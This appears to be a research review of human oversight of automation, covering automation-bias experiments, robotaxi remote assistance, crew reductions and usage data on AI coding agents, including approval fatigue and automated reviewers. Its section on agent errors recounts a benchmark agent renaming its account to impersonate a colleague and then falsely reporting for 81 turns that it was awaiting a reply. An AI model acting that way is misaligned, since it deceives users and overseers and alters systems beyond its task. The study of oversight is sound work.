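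If they are right, improving a machine can mean that its supervisor starts to make results worse instead of better. AI now outperforms people at many more tasks than it did in 2023, so this would apply to much more work today. But these experiments measure average performance, which can be a poor guide to the value of supervision. A reviewer who spoils ten routine decisions at a cost of $100 each, but prevents one error that would have cost $10,000, lowers accuracy yet reduces losses by $9,000. The results also varied enormously between experiments, and researchers chose the tasks, so the averages can't be used to predict how any particular workplace will fare.

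People may want a human involved even when this reduces accuracy. Oxford Law Blogs' *Putting a Human in the Loop* (2024) describes an experiment in which human involvement increased the uptake of automated decisions but made them less accurate.

The Joint Research Centre experiment that the EDPS cites tested professionals instead of the general public. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. First, 528 people acting as applicants added up numbers against the clock and played a game that measured how much of a loan they would pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI, a discriminatory kind that took gender and nationality into account and a fair kind that did not.

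In Italy and Germany, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, with help from a fair AI, a discriminatory AI or no AI. Even when the AI graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, although most would have earned significantly more by following the advice every time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement.

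The discriminatory AI influenced the professionals even though they ignored most of its advice. They somewhat favoured women when they worked without AI, but discriminated against women and Italians when they used the discriminatory AI, which strongly favoured men. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

It is debatable whether the professionals failed to catch an error. Their pay depended on how well the chosen applicant performed, and the discriminatory AI predicted performance correctly in about 91% of hiring cases, compared with about 85% for the fair one. They therefore had a financial reason to accept the discrimination, as an employer might in real life. The experiment is weak evidence that overseers cannot recognise bias, and better evidence that they pursue the goals they are paid for.

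A University of Washington experiment also found that people can adopt the bias of a system they oversee. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview, first on their own and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI recommendations. Their choices with the AI mirrored its bias, even though the four qualified candidates had equal credentials.

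### Aircraft and simulated drone strikes

Most experiments on automation bias have used civilian tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or enemy by the shape of its wings and tail. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct.

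Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about AI and had used it. Horowitz and Kahn estimate that it was 20% for people with the least background, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. They compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it.

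The curve is weaker evidence about automation bias than it seems, because it counts changes from wrong to right answers the same as changes from right to wrong. Someone who never changed an answer would seem to have no automation bias, even while ignoring good advice. Many participants also had good reason to want help. In five practice rounds with no time limit, they averaged 2.65 correct answers, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

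Kahn and colleagues later gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the original survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. This time they counted how often people switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice, using only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft against a guide. The cadets did so in 3.9% of the easier rounds with AI advice, and the civilians in 9.0%. In rounds where the AI was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI.

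Military training may explain the difference. The cadets study AI and military decision-making, and they switched nearly twice as often for an adviser that had supposedly undergone extensive testing as for one still being tested. But the cadets also all attended an American academy, while the civilians came from nine countries, and the cadets took the test in 2025, three years after the civilians. In the practice rounds, the cadets scored 77% and the civilians 52%. Kahn and colleagues say they cannot prove that training made the difference. Proving it would require randomly assigning cadets to receive the training or not.

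They also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and describe this as algorithm aversion. The advice was correct in only about half of the trials, so this would mean that people rejected it roughly nine out of ten times when it was correct. The figure probably includes many people who already had the right answer.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, made the consequences more vivid by showing participants photographs of children and of the destruction left by a drone strike, and telling them that mistakes in the simulation would kill innocent people. Each participant then saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians, for 0.65 seconds apiece. One image reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to remember which symbol it had. After the participant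 answered, a robot gave its opinion. The participant then answered again and chose whether to fire a missile.

The robot warned participants that it could be wrong, and it agreed or disagreed with them at random. When it disagreed, 135 students tested in a laboratory reversed their identification in 58.3% of cases, and 423 adults tested online did so in 67.3%. Since participants' initial identifications were usually right, the robot was usually wrong when it disagreed. In those cases, the students' accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%, and the online group's fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, below the 50% expected from guessing.

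A humanlike appearance made little difference. Online participants reversed 67.9% of their identifications when a talking humanoid disagreed, and 65.1% when a machine that did not look human disagreed by text. Initial confidence mattered more. The students who changed their minds had averaged 49% confidence in their first answer, compared with 66% for those who held firm.

This result is not automation bias in the strict sense, because participants could no longer see the symbol and had only an uncertain memory to compare with the robot's opinion. They also never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and the online group rated the robot as more capable at the task than themselves. Changing their answers was reasonable given that belief, but they were mistaken to hold it without evidence. Holbrook and colleagues state that the task does not resemble real military procedures for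 identifying targets.

People may resist a machine's advice more when it concerns right and wrong than when it concerns what is in a picture. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advisers in military ethical decisions, participants often questioned whether a robot could understand morality, and none reported following it blindly. However, this evidence comes from what people wrote about their own reasoning, and people who defer to a machine may not notice or may not want to admit it.

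### Comparing the civilian and military results

The results of the two military experiments differ less than they first appear to. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants changed 23% of their answers across all rounds with advice. The drone experiment's figures of 58% to 67% cover only cases in which the adviser disagreed with the participant. Because Horowitz and Kahn made the advice right or wrong at random, it should have contradicted participants about half the time. If almost nobody changed an answer that the adviser had confirmed, participants gave way in about 46% of disagreements, which is still less often than in the drone experiment.

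The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's experiment were harder to persuade than the participants in either military experiment. They could see each applicant's education, income and interview score, and many had years of experience in making such choices, while the drone participants had glimpsed what they were judging for less than a second. Whether people have their own grounds for a decision seems to matter more than whether the task is military, so the results don't show that civilians supervise machines better.

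Some evidence supports this explanation, but the results are mixed. In the nine-country survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers in response to an AI about 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Participants also switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds, where part of the aircraft was hidden. But in the smaller comparison with West Point cadets, practice scores had no significant effect on whether people followed wrong advice.

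None of these studies gave the same people a civilian and a military version of one task, a limitation that Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge, so the effect of a military setting remains unknown. One hint that imagined stakes matter comes from the drone experiment, where participants were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy", which could lead them to kill, than to change "enemy" to "civilian".

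Real crews could do better or worse than these volunteers. They have training, procedures and colleagues, and they know the consequences are real, but they also work long shifts with machines that are seldom wrong. In both military experiments the machine was wrong about as often as it was right. A crew would soon stop trusting a real system that misidentified half of all aircraft, but would have little reason to suspect one that failed once in a thousand cases. The cadets also finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, whereas Mackworth's participants began to miss more after half an hour.

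Single-session experiments cannot show whether supervision has declined over time. The West Point comparison involves tests three years apart, but on different populations, so it does not show a trend either. To measure a trend, researchers would have to give the same kind of crew the same test repeatedly and record how much of the crew's ordinary work the machine had taken over.

### Remedies that researchers have tested

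The most common proposal for helping people catch machine errors is to show them an explanation of the machine's output or a confidence level. Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither had a significant effect on the combined performance of people and AI. In a more encouraging experiment by Biermann and colleagues, described in Walter's (2023) policy brief on human oversight, a simple explanation of a biased algorithm helped more participants identify the bias.

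These results are compatible because a reviewer can know that a system is biased without knowing which of its recommendations to reject. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the researchers told participants that the discriminatory AI took gender and nationality into account, and showed them the grade it gave for each. The participants' choices still shifted in the direction of its bias.

Another approach is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues recommend requiring a period of deliberation, or showing AI advice only to people who ask for it. They cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such measures reduced overtrust in a meal-planning task. But their own participants had already given an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps most when people have enough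 information to reach a sound view of their own.

Lyell and Coiera's review suggests that varying a machine's reliability may keep people alert. This supports planting errors in the material a reviewer checks, because the reviewer then encounters failures often enough to keep looking for them.

Organisations could also divide a task between the person and the machine in advance, instead of asking people to check everything. Vaccaro and colleagues found only three experiments that tried this. On average, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.22), but the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.42 to 0.87, so the true effect could be a substantial loss or a large gain. In over 95% of the systems they studied, a person instead made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, an arrangement that often produces worse results than a good machine alone.

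The professionals in the Joint Research Centre's study wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and feedback on whether their decisions had been right. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving professionals both, along with data on their own possible biases. Feedback can be hard to provide. In hiring, for example, an employer can find out how a new recruit performs but seldom learns how a rejected applicant would have done.

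Much less is known about how people cope with supervising AI for months. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight university tutors who oversaw an AI learning assistant for three months. The assistant helped 159 statistics students with exercises, and each tutor had to review at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors' motivation suffered because they found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their comments changed anything. The study did not measure how many errors they caught.

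Faas and colleagues then changed the software. A filter let tutors choose which conversations to focus on, which made the work more stimulating, and a sharing feature gave them a sense of community. The tutors still doubted whether the work mattered, and they had some reason to, because the researchers used their comments to update the assistant only once during the three months.

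## Staffing and intervention records for vehicles, aircraft and trains

Experiments last minutes or hours, but transport companies have been reducing the crews of vehicles, aircraft and trains for decades, and some of the crew counts are public. These records can show a trend, at least in staffing. A count may fall because a machine now does a job or because the job has moved to a control room. Where a regulator sets the number of people, the count is weak evidence of how much help the machine needs.

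### How a robotaxi gets help

A self-driving car under test usually carries a safety driver, who watches the road and takes over when necessary. A driverless taxi has nobody in the driver's seat and depends on remote assistance, in which a worker elsewhere gives the car guidance while it keeps driving itself.

Seven American companies described their remote assistance in letters to Senator Edward Markey. His office released the letters as a single file, which opens with Interiano (2026), *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*. When a Motional car meets an unusual traffic control, it stops and sends a description of the scene and a proposed plan to a centre in Las Vegas. An agent there approves the plan or suggests another path, such as two lane changes to get around a blocked area. The car's software then checks the surroundings again and doesn't carry out the suggestion if it detects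 an object in the way.

Many requests are more routine, such as whether the cabin is clean or how to get past an obstacle. In its own letter, Waymo says that a car may send a request even when it could confidently proceed, and that it keeps driving while it waits. Software passes the request to a free agent with the right certification, who answers within seconds on average and then returns to the pool. Waymo adds that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before an agent answers.

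Waymo also stresses that its agents do not watch any car or group of cars. An agent is in the loop only when a car has sent a query and is waiting for the answer, so agents are out of the loop for any mistake that the software does not detect.

In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, the engineer Koopman suggests that a Waymo requesting help could count as a level 2 car for a few tens of seconds, because supplying even one necessary input makes someone a driver. Waymo says its software makes every driving decision and can reject advice. This is a good safeguard against advice that would steer a car into a visible cyclist, but it is less reliable when the advice concerns something the software could not reliably determine itself. One Waymo followed a remote agent's wrong answer and drove past a school bus with its stop sign out.

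Senator Edward J. Markey's investigation also asked about transmission delays. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which his office published in March 2026, lists average one-way delays from 100 milliseconds to at least 300. Waymo's were 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines, where about half of its agents work. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but it found no established limit for remote assistance.

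At 30 miles per hour, a car travels 11 feet in 250 milliseconds. A delay of that length matters a great deal to someone who is steering, but much less to an agent who needs several seconds to answer a stationary car. Delay probably matters more for Tesla than for the other companies, because its staff can drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort. Tesla gave Markey no figure for its delay.

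### Vehicles per agent

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote agents on duty worldwide and a fleet of 3,000 cars on 17 February 2026, or roughly 43 cars per agent. In its letter to Markey dated the same day, Waymo withheld its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential business information.

There were fewer than 43 moving cars per agent, because some of the 3,000 cars were parked or charging at any given moment. Waymo's fleet was driving just over four million miles a week. If we assume the cars averaged 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 were moving at a time, or about 23 per agent. The 70 agents included a team that dealt with collisions, police and towing, so fewer than 70 were free to answer ordinary questions.

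The ratio of workers to vehicles at Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, depended heavily on which workers were counted. In November 2023, shortly after California had suspended Cruise's driverless permits, the New York Times reported that the company employed about 1.5 operations workers per vehicle. Cruise's own figure was one remote assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars. The first ratio is more than twenty times the second, but both can be true because the newspaper's figure covered a much wider group of staff.

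The figures for Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2026 are weak evidence of a fall in the number of people per car. The number appears to have more than halved if Waymo's whole fleet is divided by its agents. Counting only the cars on the road, Waymo had 23 cars per agent, not far above Cruise's 15 to 20. The companies also served different cities with different software, and the comparison rests on two readings three years apart.

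A second set of figures from Waymo would be more useful. By September 2026 the company was operating in 13 metropolitan areas, but Herger (2026) notes in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* that it kept the size of its fleet private. Without new fleet and agent counts, outsiders cannot tell whether the ratio of vehicles to agents has risen since February.

### How often people step in

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their remote staff intervene. May Mobility argued that companies do not measure this in a standard way, so the numbers could mislead. Waymo said that the raw number of requests is irrelevant to how well its software performs, and that rivals could learn from the details.

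The objection about misleading numbers is partly valid, because a question about litter on the back seat would count the same as one about a blocked road. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the car's driving plan. The companies withheld that figure too, although it would exclude questions about litter.

Waymo said that software improvements had "materially reduced" requests per mile and that it expected this to continue. California's records allow a partial check of this claim. In 2024 the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) defined a "stoppage event" as one in which a car stops, cannot proceed without outside help, and stays there for a set time. The threshold is 30 seconds for fleet totals and two minutes for reports on individual incidents.

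*Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) counts 161,824 remote-assistance stops in California from these filings for the third quarter of 2026. That is 4.9 per 1,000 miles, the same rate as in the second quarter. Waymo's mileage rose 18% between the quarters, so stops must have risen by about as much.

The public numbers for 2026 show remote help growing at about the same rate as driving, which is not what one would expect if each car needed less and less help. This doesn't refute Waymo, because two quarters are a short period and requests that a car resolves while moving never become stops. The rate of one stop every 200 miles is also not comparable with the interventions every 2.5 to 5 miles that the New York Times reported at Cruise, since Cruise's figure included brief exchanges with moving cars.

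The stops also account for little work. California has about 73 an hour, and even if each took five minutes of an agent's time, about six agents could handle them all. Waymo's other agents must be answering shorter requests, covering other states or on standby.

Motional disclosed how the mix of its remote interactions changed, but not how their frequency did. Getting past unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of them in 2022 and about 6% by 2026. Those percentages fit either a large drop in the overall rate or no change. Suppose there were originally 100 interactions per 1,000 miles, 10 of them for other reasons. If those 10 stayed constant, the total has fallen to fewer than 11, but the total could also still be 100, with interactions for other reasons up from 10 to 94.

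Spare agents matter most during events like the San Francisco power cut. Waymo at first claimed that its stoppage data for that day was confidential. In a later filing to the CPUC, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars had operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. The cars had little trouble with the dark traffic signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation began to far exceed the usual volume, and Waymo suspended the service 55 minutes later.

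The fleet logged 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in that area, although ordinary congestion caused some of them. In over 96% of cases the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo has since added an alert for sudden surges in such requests. Zoox said in its letter to Markey that it tracks how busy its remote staff are and can withdraw robotaxis from service when the staff are too busy. This protects the supervision ratio but reduces the number of rides.

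### Why disengagement reports are a poor guide

California also has an older series on interventions. Companies that test self-driving cars in the state must report each year how far they drove and how often a safety driver had to take control, which is known as a disengagement. Waymo's engineers took over 63 times in 352,000 miles in 2017, or once every 5,600 miles, according to Claims Journal (2018). For 2019, the company reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or one every 13,000 miles, according to The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*. At face value, the disengagement rate fell by more than half in two years.

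However, this rate, like any intervention rate, also reflects how attentive the driver is. It depends too on the route, which the company chooses. Apple went from about one mile per disengagement to 118 within a year, but Claims Journal (2020) notes that the company also cut its test mileage significantly. A company can also do its hardest testing in a state that doesn't require reports. Waymo and Cruise dismissed the measure as uninformative, even though they scored well on it.

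The bigger problem for anyone studying supervision is that the disengagement reports cover the period when someone sits behind the wheel, and cars leave the series once they enter commercial service without that person. Companies drove over 9 million test miles in California in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless, according to the California State Assembly. Waymo's passenger service drove about 62 million miles in the same twelve months, according to monthly figures compiled by Platform Aeronaut, a website that tracks state filings.

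### Cockpit jobs that disappeared

Airlines have been reducing crews for much longer. A long-haul airliner of the 1940s often had five people in the cockpit: two pilots, a flight engineer, a navigator and a radio operator. Better voice radio let the pilots handle communication themselves. Inertial navigation, which works out an aircraft's position from its own movements, replaced the navigator in the 1960s and 1970s. In the 1980s, computers that monitored the engines and other systems took over most of the flight engineer's work.

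Pilots' unions fought the last of these changes, the removal of the flight engineer. In 1981 a US presidential task force concluded that two pilots could safely fly the new generation of jets without one, and airlines adopted two-person crews over the following decades.

Fatal accident rates in airline flying fell steeply over the same period. Engines, weather radar and collision warnings also improved, so the decline can't be attributed to smaller crews. Still, the industry removed three of the five people from the cockpit while flying became safer, which supports the view that having fewer supervisors does not necessarily mean worse supervision. Each of the three had a fairly distinct set of tasks, and the industry removed the person after finding another reliable way to do them.

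Some drone deliveries no longer use the observers that early American services posted along the route to watch for other aircraft. In 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) allowed Amazon to fly drones beyond its pilots' sight using onboard equipment that detects and avoids other aircraft.

### Supervisors who moved

When a metro line becomes driverless, more of the work is done away from the trains. At grade 4, the highest level of train automation, trains run with no staff aboard. Paris converted its busy line 1 to grade 4 by the end of 2012, after fitting doors along the platform edges. Controllers now supervise the trains from a central room, and the operator moved the line's drivers to other lines and jobs.

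In a 2015 study of the productivity of driverless metros, Cohen, Barron and colleagues found that driverless operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The wage savings depended on whether the remaining staff earned more. Driverless metros still need staff to help passengers, deal with stuck doors and reach trains that have broken down.

Metros could run without drivers decades before robotaxis, and with far simpler computers, because their operators control the surroundings. Tunnels, fences and platform doors keep people off the track, and a train in trouble can usually just stop. A robotaxi can stop too, but if it stops in a junction it obstructs other road users, as has happened in San Francisco.

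When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car to monitor it. In January 2026 the company began offering some rides without an employee in the car. Its remote operators, in Austin and Palo Alto, work through a queue of requests for help and, according to Tesla's letter to Markey, "do not connect to vehicles at will". An operator who waits for a request cannot notice a mistake that the software has missed, as an employee in the car could. The change in what supervisors do may therefore matter more than the change in their number.

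Delivery drone operations have more machines per person. Under the US rule for small drones, in force since 2016, a pilot may fly only one at a time and must keep it in sight, unless the FAA grants an exception. Delivery companies have obtained exceptions, and a pilot at Wing, a sister company of Waymo, can oversee more than twenty drones at once. Software plans the routes and keeps the drones apart, while the pilot watches for anomalies and doesn't steer.

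In August 2025 the FAA proposed a general rule for flights beyond visual line of sight that would replace most of these individual exceptions. It would shift responsibility from the pilot of each aircraft to the company, which would appoint flight coordinators to oversee the drones and an operations supervisor responsible for safety. A basic delivery permit would cover up to 100 active aircraft, and a company with a larger fleet would need a certificate that involves closer scrutiny. Advance approval of the aircraft and the organisation would therefore replace some of the human supervision of individual flights.

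### Where the reduction stopped

The number of pilots in an airliner has stayed at two for about forty years. Aviation rules require both, however capable the autopilot is. Manufacturers have proposed a limited relaxation called extended minimum-crew operations, in which one of the two pilots rests during the cruise while the other flies alone.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency commissioned a study of letting one pilot fly while the other rests. The researchers reported in 2025 that they could not show this to be as safe as having two pilots at the controls, at least with current cockpits. A lone pilot might fall asleep or become incapacitated without anyone noticing, and nobody would be there to catch that pilot's errors. The resting pilot would need time to wake up fully before taking over in an emergency. The controls would also be unattended whenever the lone pilot went to the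 toilet.

These problems explain why the second pilot has outlasted the flight engineer. Automation can do many of the second pilot's tasks, but part of the job is to supervise the first pilot and take over if necessary. Replacing the second pilot would require a system that can recognise when the first pilot is failing and then fly the aircraft to a safe landing.

Some metros automated the movement of their trains long before they had a substitute for everything else a driver does, and they still keep staff aboard. Trains on London's Victoria line have run automatically between stations since it opened in 1968, but each still has an operator in the cab who closes the doors and starts the train. Removing the operator would require changes to trains, platforms and evacuation arrangements in old, narrow tunnels, as well as an agreement with the unions. Trains on the Docklands Light Railway,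 which opened in east London in 1987, have no driver's cab but carry a member of staff who looks after the doors and can drive if the automation fails.

In December 2023, China's transport ministry issued guidance calling for at least one remote operator for every three fully driverless taxis. According to the website Human Progress, the ratio reflected concern about traffic safety and the political sensitivity of job losses among taxi drivers, and the authorities have since loosened it. At one to three, Waymo would need 1,000 people on duty instead of 70 for its 3,000 cars.

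A fixed ratio is easy to check, and it provides spare capacity when many cars need help at once. But it isn't evidence that a Chinese robotaxi needed fourteen times as much supervision as a Waymo, particularly if the rule was partly meant to protect jobs. A company that improves its cars also can't use fewer staff per car until the regulator changes the ratio.

American regulators have mostly regulated the cars rather than their staffing. After repeated incidents in construction zones, California took Waymo's driverless cars off its freeways in November 2026, and the company paused freeway rides nationwide (Sataua, 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*). Such an order reduces the number of difficult situations the cars get into, but the company still decides how many people should be ready when one arises.

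## Usage records of AI software agents

Robotaxi companies do not publish their intervention rates, but makers of AI coding agents have published a good deal about theirs. An agent's log records every instruction, approval and interruption, so a company can count them across millions of sessions. However, these companies also sell the agents and choose which counts to publish, and a log cannot show whether the user was paying attention.

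A software agent combines a language model with software that lets it act, for example by editing files, running commands or sending messages. The user states a goal, the model turns it into a plan, and the agent carries out the plan step by step, often revising it along the way. In a report published by the research institute Data & Society in July 2026, Passi and Singh point out that users hand over decisions about how to do the work as well as the work itself.

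### Where a person can step in

Someone who asks an agent to move a customer database to a new server could read the plan first, approve each command, interrupt when something looks wrong, or check the new database at the end. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of what AI agents can do, the person sees different information at each point. A user who approves only the plan cannot catch a wrong setting in one command. If the agent asks only after it has done something irreversible, the user learns of the action but cannot prevent it. Passi and Singh note that a pause button helps only a user who can tell what the agent has done and when to press it.

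Checking the result takes the least time, but it often comes long after the error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traces the errors in 95 failed agent runs. The median error entered 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap before an error became visible was 67% of the run. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in most of those runs no agent acted on that evidence.

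In one run, an agent was supposed to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A user watching the run could have stopped the agent when it renamed the account. A user who checked only the result would have learned that the job had failed, but might have missed the change to the company's user directory. These were benchmark runs with no human supervisor, and a language model did the tracing, so they show where a person could have helped but not whether one would have. Mitchell and colleagues also argue that people need to supervise agents during the run, because reviews of output miss too much.

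### Longer turns

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the most detailed public study of how people supervise agents. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and the public interface (API) that other companies use to build agents on its Claude models.

A turn begins when Claude Code starts work and ends when it finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and hardly changed over several months. But the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Anthropic suggests that it fell because the user base doubled by mid-February and people went back from holiday projects to more narrowly defined work.

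The growth therefore occurred in a very small share of use, and most people still got a response from the agent within a minute. Turn length is also a poor measure of supervision. A user may watch for all 45 minutes or leave, and a faster model shortens the turn even if the user does nothing differently. Anthropic observes that the increase was smooth, with no jumps when it released new models, and infers that growing trust and more ambitious tasks contributed to it, along with better models.

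Between August and December 2025, Anthropic's own staff reduced their interventions from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their most difficult tasks doubled. The rise in success suggests that staff intervened less because the agent needed less help, rather than because they had stopped paying attention. However, these staff work for the company that makes the agent, and a language model judged which tasks had succeeded.

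### What an interruption shows

Claude Code originally asked for approval before each action by default, but users could choose to auto-approve everything. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, auto-approved everything in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic concludes that experienced users have switched from approving each step to active monitoring.

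This reading is reasonable, because people who had switched on auto-approve and walked away would interrupt less. But the study compares newer users with more experienced ones, which is not the same as measuring a trend over time. It included only people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in February must have averaged about five a day. People who used an agent that heavily were probably unusual from the start.

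People who stop using the agent also drop out of the comparison. Suppose that 20 of 100 new users auto-approve everything, the other 80 approve by hand, and nobody changes their habits. If 16 of the 20 keep using the agent but only 24 of the 80 do, the share of users who auto-approve rises from 20% to 40%. The chart would look like growing trust even though no user had come to trust the agent more. Anthropic could rule this out by following the same people from their first session.

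The interruption rate also depends on whether it is measured per turn or per action. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, found that each instruction from a novice led to about five actions by the agent, and each instruction from an expert to about twelve. Its experts are people who know the subject of the task well, and they are not necessarily long-standing users. If the turns of new and experienced users differ by a similar amount, new users interrupt once in 100 actions and experienced users about once in 133. The rate per action would then fall with experience, while the rate per turn rises.

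An interruption doesn't necessarily mean the user caught an error. In Anthropic's sample of 500,000 interruptions, users stepped in 32% of the time to supply missing technical context or corrections. Another 17% of the time they did so because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and some users interrupted because they already had what they needed. If experienced users have the same mix of reasons, they interrupt to add context or corrections in about 3% of turns. Nobody knows how often they should have done so but didn't. Anthropic notes that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

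### Simple and complex tasks

Anthropic examined nearly a million tool calls (single actions such as editing a file or sending an email) made through its public API. A person appeared to be involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as changing a line of code, and in 67% on the most complex, such as writing a compiler. Approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and complex tasks may also come disproportionately from experienced users.

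Both percentages are upper bounds on the human involvement visible in the calls, because Anthropic found that the language model used to classify them sometimes labeled a call as involving a person when none was involved. However, the company cannot see whether customers review an agent's work later, outside the API. Across all tasks, 73% of calls appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. About 8,000 actions in the sample (0.8%) appeared to be irreversible, although some were probably tests.

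Average supervision could fall even if nobody changes how they supervise, because people are involved in a smaller share of calls on complex tasks than on simple ones. If calls were split evenly between the simplest and most complex tasks, people would be involved in 77% of them. If the complex share grew to 80%, the average would drop to 71%. Anthropic's later study suggests that work is shifting towards more complex tasks, since the estimated value of an average Claude Code session rose by 27% between October 2025 and April 2026.

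Claude Code partly makes up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. It most often asked in order to offer a choice between approaches. Like a robotaxi requesting help, however, it asks only about uncertainty that it detects.

In the later study, people made about 70% of planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, but only about 20% of decisions about how to carry out the work. When sessions ran into trouble, 15% of those led by experts still ended in a verified success, compared with 4% of those led by novices. This fits the view that supervisors need to understand the work, though experts may also give better instructions from the start. Anthropic excluded agents that run without a user in the conversation. It describes these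 agents, which people are least likely to be watching, as a substantial share of activity.

### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives evidence that users approve many commands with little scrutiny. Users approve 97% of requests for permission to run a command, but the same users reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents. The approval rate alone proves little, since most commands are probably harmless. But users evidently read the plans, perhaps because plans are fewer and easier to understand than commands.

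Many users avoid permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. By June 2026, nearly half of Claude Code's command-line users had set rules that let some commands run without approval, and this share was growing by about one percentage point a week.

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to find out how well people review commands. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

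The decline supports the idea of approval fatigue, which Turan's simulation assumed. But fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because the real testers missed about 83% of dangerous commands even early on, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer started out perfect. Shorter sessions would not have helped much. The decline may also overstate how much individual testers tired, since those who reached 50 requests may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

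These testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no code or data of their own to lose, so developers working on their own projects might be more careful. Anthropic also chose the commands and had a product to promote. But even if real users caught dangerous commands at three times the testers' rate of 13.6%, they would still miss most of them.

Faas and colleagues draw a stricter conclusion about such approvals. They follow an account in which an overseer stands outside the process and corrects it, while a person who must approve every output is part of the process. On this view, someone who approves outputs routinely provides no oversight, even though nothing can happen without their approval.

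### Automated reviewers

Anthropic responded by handing most approvals to another AI model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the feature as a preview on 24 March, and by 14 August it was the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. The automated reviewer allows safe actions and blocks risky ones. When an action is blocked, the agent tries another approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to approve actions by hand again. OpenAI has a similar reviewer, and Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that sessions using it stop for human approval roughly 200 times less often.

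In Anthropic's test, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers had seen. It blocked 800 that a person had approved, while people blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring approval from both would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%, but a person would have had to review every command.

Evidence from real use also favors automated review over manual approval, but it is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with automated review. Users chose their own mode, so some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

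The share of actions that people approve in advance clearly fell within months. Human supervision of individual commands fell too, because the reviewer is automated. But if the test is a fair guide, the approvals were mostly nominal, and users lost little protection. The main drawback may be that users now see mostly the cases the reviewer has flagged, so they are less likely to notice a dangerous action that it fails to flag.

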